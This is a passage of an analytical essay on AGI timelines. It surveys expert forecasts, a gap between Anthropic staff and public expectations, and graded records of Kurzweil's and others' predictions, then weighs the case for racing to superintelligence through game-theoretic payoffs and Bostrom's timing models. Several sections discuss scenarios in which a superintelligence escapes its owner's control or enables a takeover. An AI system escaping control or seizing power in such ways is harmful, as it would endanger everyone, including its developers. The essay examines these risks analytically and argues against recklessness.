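The Forecasting Research Institute's question was much narrower than those on the podcasts. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale for no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecast is for the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could run in a data centre for years without meeting this definition if the company kept it for internal use or if it performed badly in one profession.

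The median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The panel's figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039, or about 20% overall, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

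Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress, at least in the near future. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumes, AI would get from three hours to eight in less than six months.

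The 2050 forecast could still be right, because most of the remaining work may lie between passing a software benchmark and doing every desk job. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's report on Anthropic, and some members might answer differently now. The experts were paying attention to the news, and between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 they raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. They changed their views more slowly than Patel, whose forecast moved by several years in three months.

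### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff the same questions. They surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, all in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Some of the figures below come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

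| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | Over 50% |
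| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups agree about what AI can do today but disagree about the next few months. TecnoAndroid infers that privileged access to new models can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected opinions of today's AI as well. Experience with AI does matter, since 56% of Americans who regularly use it at work think it will manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% think so. Much of the remaining gap may be due to selection, since people who think AI will change everything by 2030 are more likely to apply for a job at a company that says so.

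Among Anthropic staff, agreement drops from 91% when the question is about a Nobel-level discovery to a little over half when it is about most of their own job. Among the public, 39% agree on the discovery question. By this rough comparison, the choice of event affects the answer nearly as much as working at Anthropic does. AI could make a discovery by succeeding brilliantly once, but to do most of a job it would have to handle nearly everything that comes up.

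At the 17.1% annual growth the staff forecast, the US economy would double in less than four and a half years. It grew by 2.2% in 2025. Most staff also expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, though 95% of them think Anthropic itself will have more employees a year from now.

### Capability first, the economy much later

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and organisations adapting to them. They expect the last stage to take decades, even if the first goes quickly.

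Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized the building and the work to suit, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee those fields. They also think AI will learn more slowly in those settings. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but hospitals won't let it practise on millions of patients. Passing a bar exam is also weak evidence that a program can do a lawyer's job, because the exam doesn't test most of that work.

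This is a strong argument against 17% growth in 2030, and it makes the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates look sensible. It is weaker against the forecasts for AI research, because an AI company needs no outside customer to start the loop and can reorganise itself around a new tool in weeks.

Patel accepts more of this than his forecast date suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens after AI research is automated. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly at that point. The history of electric motors is a poor guide if they do, because motors could not help rearrange factories, but it is a good guide if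 real-world experience remains scarce.

### Who gains from a near date

Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI. Huang declared AGI for a second time in September, in a post about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia chips, as Duprey (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. TechSpot noted his commercial interest in the claim with the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the week of his March declaration, he also said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of AI.

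Companies that train models have their own reasons to predict that AGI is near. They need investors to pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives, and investors are easier to persuade if AGI is expected soon rather than in 2050. A near date also helps with hiring, because ambitious researchers want to be present when it happens. Jacobs notes that legal terms between OpenAI and Microsoft also depend on whether anyone has achieved AGI. Leaders may also have good motives for choosing urgent language. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

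Forecasters' interests don't predict their dates very well, though. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and says 2040, while its head says 2028 or 2029. Christiano helps oversee OpenAI and is asking the industry to slow down. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and gives some of the nearest dates. A near date can also be bad for business, since a company that says its next product might escape control invites regulation. Sceptics have something at stake as well; Marcus, for example, has made a bet.

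Self-interest probably explains the declarations that AGI has arrived better than it explains the forecasts. Huang risks nothing by making such a declaration, because his definition of AGI is loose enough that nobody can prove him wrong. Hassabis takes more of a risk by saying "2028 or 2029", because people will be able to check in three years.

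## How earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those dates have passed, so he has a longer record than almost anyone else who has predicted a date for the singularity. He counted 86% of the 2009 predictions as right or nearly right. Independent graders put the figure at less than half, and they rated the 2019 predictions much worse.

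### Two tests by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organised both independent tests. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the first. Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded them in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Everyone graded at least ten, and one person graded all 172. Kurzweil had obviously picked 2009 because it was ten years away, so the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

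The first group of volunteers made 531 judgements of Kurzweil's predictions, split roughly evenly between true and false: 27% true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecided, 14% weakly false and 32% false. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, though nobody randomised the order of the predictions for them.

Armstrong and his co-authors still found 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. One said that people would be combining idle computing power on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But the score should be compared with what an ordinary well-informed person would have got in 1999, which nobody knows.

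In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgements of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (101% in total because of rounding).

Kurzweil's score fell from 42% for his ten-year predictions to 24% for his twenty-year predictions. The rules were also stricter the second time, because a prediction had to be true in 2019 itself. For example, he had predicted that most teaching and meetings would take place remotely. That came true a few months late, but only because of a pandemic, which Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore.

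### How one book can score 86% and 42%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from one of his books. He marked 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a year or two, which together make 86%. He marked another 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and credited himself with 102, as the science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He was still quoting the 86% figure in an interview with Fortune (2017). The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admiring article had cited to support that figure, and put their accuracy at 7%.

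| Grader | Predictions | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | For 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various years | 7% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how graders divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which scores 50% if the halves count as two predictions but is a miss if they count as one. Splitting can't explain most of the gap. Armstrong counted 25 more statements than Kurzweil did, but even if all 25 were misses and Kurzweil's verdicts on the rest stood,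 Kurzweil would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

Predictions that came true late explain even less, because the "essentially correct" predictions add only eight percentage points to Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's volunteers had already allowed two extra years.

Whether a prediction counts as correct also depends on how its wording is read. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he marked this correct because music players and cameras contain computers. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and his evidence included phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he got close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already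 in common use, but Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to make up about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

Kurzweil complains that critics pick out a handful of misses and read them uncharitably. The charge of selective picking is fair against some bloggers, but not against volunteers who graded the whole list in random order. The charge of uncharitable reading is harder to dismiss, because some volunteers may not have known about gadgets that already existed, and a hostile reader can mark a vague prediction false as easily as its author can mark it true. Still, someone who planned a business around keyboardless computers in 1999 would not have had cameras in mind.

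Calling a forecast "off by a few years" can also hide a large error when the quantity grows exponentially. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he counted this as nearly right because IBM was due to switch one on in 2012. By his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one running in late 2010.

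### Which kinds of prediction did well

The volunteers agreed unanimously on five of the statements for 2019, and judged all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing sense of touch at a distance. Kurzweil also expected chips built from carbon nanotubes. The best-scoring statements were about society. He predicted that there would still be an underclass, and that people would still be fighting over privacy while databases stored nearly every move they made.

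A commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Kurzweil was right that neural networks would be in wide use, and speech recognition and machine translation arrived more or less by 2019, which few people would have guessed from the programs of 1999. He had also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

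Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy were among his least accurate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the American increase was about 0.2 years annually. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching the faster rate from 2011 to 2029.

This record is more encouraging for his 2029 prediction than for his 2045 one. The Turing test is mainly a test of software, where his predictions have done best, while merging people with machines also needs new hardware, new medicine and millions of willing customers. If his dates are ten years early, the two events would come in 2039 and 2055. If they take twice as long as he expected, counting from 1999 for the first and 2005 for the second, they would come in 2059 and 2085. Neither correction is very reliable, because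 his errors vary widely by subject.

Armstrong and his colleagues advised readers to trust Kurzweil's model, the exponential growth of computing, more than his judgement. That was reasonable in 2014, but by 2023 his formula was about a hundred times ahead of real chips. His standard for judging his 2029 prediction is generous. He said that if a machine failed the Turing test that year and passed in 2033, his vision would still have been "essentially correct", although he would have lost the bet.

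### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But about a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast: 21 of the 62 predictions the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributed to everyone else. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check until they have retired. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little evidence for it. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five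 years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, which wasn't surprising, since AI researchers get no feedback on such forecasts. The finding became well known, but Katja Grace discovered that it was based on a mistake, which she described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The paper instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave an argument could be counted as an amateur. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

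When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by occupation, the groups looked different:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So experts differ from amateurs, though this may be due to who chooses to work on AGI, as with Anthropic's staff, rather than to what experts know. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, also reports that people who volunteer a date in public predict AI about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

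Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. He argued that the main conclusion holds because experts still disagree wildly and many of the dates they predicted for AI have passed without it.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions looked much like all the rest, and inferred that current ones probably had the same flaws. This argument is weaker. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that only short predictions have had time to fail, so the failures are a biased sample of old forecasts. If one person in 2000 said "ten years" and another said "forty", only the first could have been proved wrong by 2012. Not all early researchers expected AI soon. When the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median estimate was fifty years.

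### The dates people remember

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. None of the other well-known predictions has come true so far, though the dates for two of them have not yet passed.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Missed |
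| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power of a human brain in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Hardware came early, without the intelligence |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | About 2001 | AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Musk | 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans within five years | Missed |
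| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | The same, by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Open |

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at 10 trillion operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed in about 2000 and graphics cards costing under $1,000 did in about 2017, well ahead of his forecast, but neither advance produced a human-level machine. Either his estimate of the brain was too low or hardware wasn't the main obstacle, and a forecaster who predicts AI's arrival from hardware alone can't tell which.

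Vinge was right to rule out anything before 2005, and his range has four years left to run. Yudkowsky's date came from a time when he hoped his own small institute would build the machine. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. Musk has never announced such a change of mind. His forecast was five years away in 2020, and since 2024 it has stayed one or two years away. (Von Foerster's infinite population, due last month, didn't arrive either.)

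### Forecasts that were too slow

People have underestimated AI just as confidently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that AI might be near its limits and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. Armstrong and his colleagues credit him with seeing difficulties that the field's experts had missed, such as how badly programs coped with ambiguity. But he didn't foresee that researchers would find ways around them. By the time Armstrong and his colleagues were writing, digital computers could beat anyone at chess and at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay.

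Errors in more recent forecasts are easier to measure. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about when AI would be able to do particular tasks.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Done in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | Done by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
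| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by 2022 |

Researchers' forecast of when a program could win the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, was 25 years too late. A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The researchers had expected a robot to fold laundry decades before a program could win the contest.

Professional forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid a group of them to predict the best score that AI would reach by June 2022 on a set of competition problems called MATH. Their central forecast was 13%, but the actual score was 50%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical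 Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Armstrong and Sotala used an example from mathematics to explain why the arrival of AI is so hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", which money and hard work can accomplish, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought a proof probably wasn't close because the problem was so old. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI. Armstrong and Sotala were right that insights are hard to predict, but many readers would have taken that as a reason to expect a long wait.

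Survey forecasts have started to catch up with the pace of AI progress. In 2022, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047. As of this August, the AI Futures Project's model was still underestimating the pace of progress.

Forecasters have expected technologies too early when people must build, wear, buy or allow them. Lately, they have also expected progress too late on text tasks that a program can do and whose results can be checked quickly. AI research falls somewhere between these cases because code is quick to check but large experiments take longer.

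The list of surprises is also biased, in the opposite direction from the list of failures. In 2026, a 2016 forecast that something would happen in 2050 can be shown to be wrong only if it has already happened. If the forecast was far too optimistic, nobody will know until 2050. The errors found by grading long forecasts early are therefore all predictions that were too slow, whereas many short forecasts turn out to have been too fast.

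### Grading forecasts of something that hasn't happened

Until the singularity happens, every predicted date that passes will have been wrong, even if the method behind it was sound, so a string of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts notes that a reasonable forecaster might keep predicting the same wait as the years pass. Suppose someone in 1960 thought human-level AI had a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait would be about twenty years. If it hadn't arrived by 2000 and the forecaster kept the same estimate, the median wait would still be about twenty years. Even if 3.5% had been exactly right, there was about a one-in-four chance of forty years without human-level AI, so the unchanged forecast could be sound despite looking foolish.

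A sensible forecaster would have started to lower the 3.5% at some point in those forty years, and would raise it again after a year like 2026. We should worry when the predicted number of years stays the same whatever happens. The company leaders and modellers who now predict one to four years have at least broken with the old habit of predicting twenty, and most of them can name the results that changed their estimates.

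A track record is more useful for forecasts about things that can be checked repeatedly. Forecasters get feedback every year on chip prices, test scores and the spread of new products, and someone whose product forecasts are always too early should trust their next date less. Takeoff provides no such feedback, and no forecast of its speed has yet come due. All the predictions graded here are about when something would arrive.

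## Why expecting a rapid takeoff can make speed look right

The usual argument for hurrying depends on an untested forecast, that takeoff will be fast. It goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. Takeoff will be fast.
3. Whoever gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
4. A rival will not wait for us.
5. We would use the power better than the rival would.
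6. So we should hurry.

"We" usually means the United States and the rival is usually China, though a company can make the same argument about a careless competitor. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes one advocate, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He stated the third premise outright in 2024, writing that those with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it.

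The list leaves out the premise that the winner will be able to control the machine, and most of the objections are about that premise.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 2³, or 8, times as capable.

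| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate how the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts any lead today's front-runner has at a few months. Hardly anyone would risk a disaster to gain or keep such a lead if capability doubled every year, but some people would if it doubled every month.

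An eightfold lead may still not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI at capability level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. If capability doubled with each level, AI at level 30 would be about 33,000 times as capable as AI at level 15. A three-month lead would produce that gap only if capability doubled every six days.

### If one of the premises is wrong

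If superintelligence is fifty years away, a country may still want a strong AI industry, but it has little reason to cut safety work now to gain a lead that its rivals would have decades to close.

If takeoff is slow, countries face only ordinary competition. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that nobody won an electricity race. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. He likens AI in a slow takeoff to the stealth bomber, because countries without stealth bombers had only slightly worse planes, whereas countries without nuclear weapons had nothing comparable. In a slow takeoff, a country probably gains more by using AI well throughout its economy than by inventing the next model a few months early. Alexander complains that some people inconsistently call AI a normal technology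 when someone raises safety and a race when someone proposes a delay.

A fast takeoff might also fail to give anyone a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would require AI to improve military power in a sudden jump, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. New weapons also need factories, which take time to build, and a rival might steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level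 would stop the best-resourced governments. If the advantage isn't decisive, a country can recover from coming second, so winning the race matters less while the risks stay much the same.

If the rival would wait, hurrying prevents nothing, and the leader has time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's approach could change quickly, so their observation is a better reason for the United States to watch China closely than to assume it will never race.

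The fifth premise is the only moral one. A government that cares only about its own security can drop it and still want to race. Everyone else needs it to justify racing, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that it holds even for a democracy. Whoever controlled the machine, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time to design safeguards.

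Alexander doubts the premise for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks a singularity would create so much wealth that it would hardly matter who was in charge, as long as they weren't a sadist, and that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that condition. This is a guess about how people behave once nobody can resist them, and history gives some reason to doubt it. But if he is right, there is less reason to race, because losing to any of them would be tolerable.

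### Winning the race and losing control

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing but argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. A machine that gives its owner a decisive military advantage must be able to overpower the strongest armies, so an owner who loses control of it is in as much danger as anyone else. The advantage also depends on a sudden jump in capability, which is when engineers have the least time to check whether their methods of control still work. Alexander makes the same point about an overnight takeoff, in which nobody could debug one version of the AI before a vastly stronger one replaced it.

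War is another danger. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. If the project's security is poor, the rival can steal the work and keep pace, but if it is good, the rival may decide that only an attack will stop the project. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't notice the project, or expects to win. If the rival doesn't understand the stakes, it isn't racing, so there is no reason to race against it. A project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. And if the rival expects to win, the race must be close, so neither side has time to spare for safety.

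This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker as a prediction of war, because bombing American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. It also assumes that governments are rational and well informed, and a government that thinks superintelligence will be easy to control won't see the trap.

Even a government that sees the risk of losing control might build superintelligence. In an example from the paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, the United States takes the smaller risk and builds.

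The calculation looks different for humanity as a whole. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The world then faces a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds a superintelligence, and 10% of 20%, or 2%, if it holds back. Building would halve the danger to the country but multiply the danger to humanity by five. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when colleagues worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

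### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from those payoffs and revise them in three steps. The table shows one country's payoffs. The last row, calculated from their numbers, shows how confident that country must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

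| What happens | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough | Over 33% |

When both sides race, they increase several risks at once, which lowers the expected benefit for each. Making AI do what its designers intend would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it wouldn't stop a dictator from misusing the AI, a frightened rival from starting a war, or people from gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And tests for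 dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

A country that wins by racing alone may not gain a decisive advantage, which lowers the payoff for racing alone. If neither side races, countries could share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the risk of war, which raises the payoff for holding back together. This creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

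The first two revisions don't change what a self-interested country should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second one, but by their numbers a country still never does worse by racing. The case against racing therefore depends on the last revision, which assumes that cooperation would work well enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone. Advocates of racing doubt that it would.

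Only the order of the payoffs is meant to be trusted, so the 33% isn't an estimate of anything. The dispute is mainly about that order. A leader who would rather dominate the world than share it safely, and who expects to keep control of the machine, is still in a prisoner's dilemma, but one who thinks a lone winner would probably lose control, or have to fight a war first, is in a trust dilemma.

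Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma in which a country gets a payoff of 10 if neither side races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

### The lives lost by waiting

Some people favor building superintelligence quickly even if no rival is trying to build it first, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

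In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better than either, because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

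P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is how fast research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research halves it every year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If research reduces it by only a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months, with the risk still almost 19% at launch. In both cases, waiting longer would lose more expected life than it saves.

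The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today won't die for decades. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best wait in the slow case from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population will age.

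The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that for someone who counts future generations equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay that long would waste only a small part of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. He also noted in that paper that concern for existing people alone would favour speed. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best date overall would require considering factors that the paper leaves out.

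In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says this warning is not enough. He objects that the paper ignores how much living people care about future generations, and he thinks few of them would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a possible thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and the paper doesn't mention consent.

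Even Bostrom recommends speed only until developers reach AGI. He thinks they should then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A front-runner could use its lead to pause without a treaty, but in a close race it may not have a lead.

### Unused computing power

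Altman preferred that AGI arrive early, partly because he feared a compute overhang. Bostrom lists the same worry among the ways a pause could go wrong. If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the first company to resume can make a sudden jump in capability, and society will have had no experience with intermediate models.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose companies stop large training runs for two years. If calculations per dollar double every 2.1 years and software efficiency triples every year, then by the end of the pause the same budget buys about 17 times as much effective computing power, which is a large step to take at once. But software would probably improve more slowly without large models to experiment on, and the jump would be much smaller if the pause also covered chip production and research into algorithms.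 Regulators could also make companies restart in stages.

The overhang argument can also count against racing. A race attracts money for more data centres, and if someone then discovers a much more efficient algorithm, those data centres become the overhang. Concern about an overhang is therefore a reason to design a pause carefully, but it supports going faster only if that would leave less unused capacity.

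### Whether anyone can stop it

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, in reply to the worry that restraint is pointless if superintelligence is bound to arrive. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists agreed to a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or gene editing of babies, with little explicit coordination. When a scientist in China edited embryos that became babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

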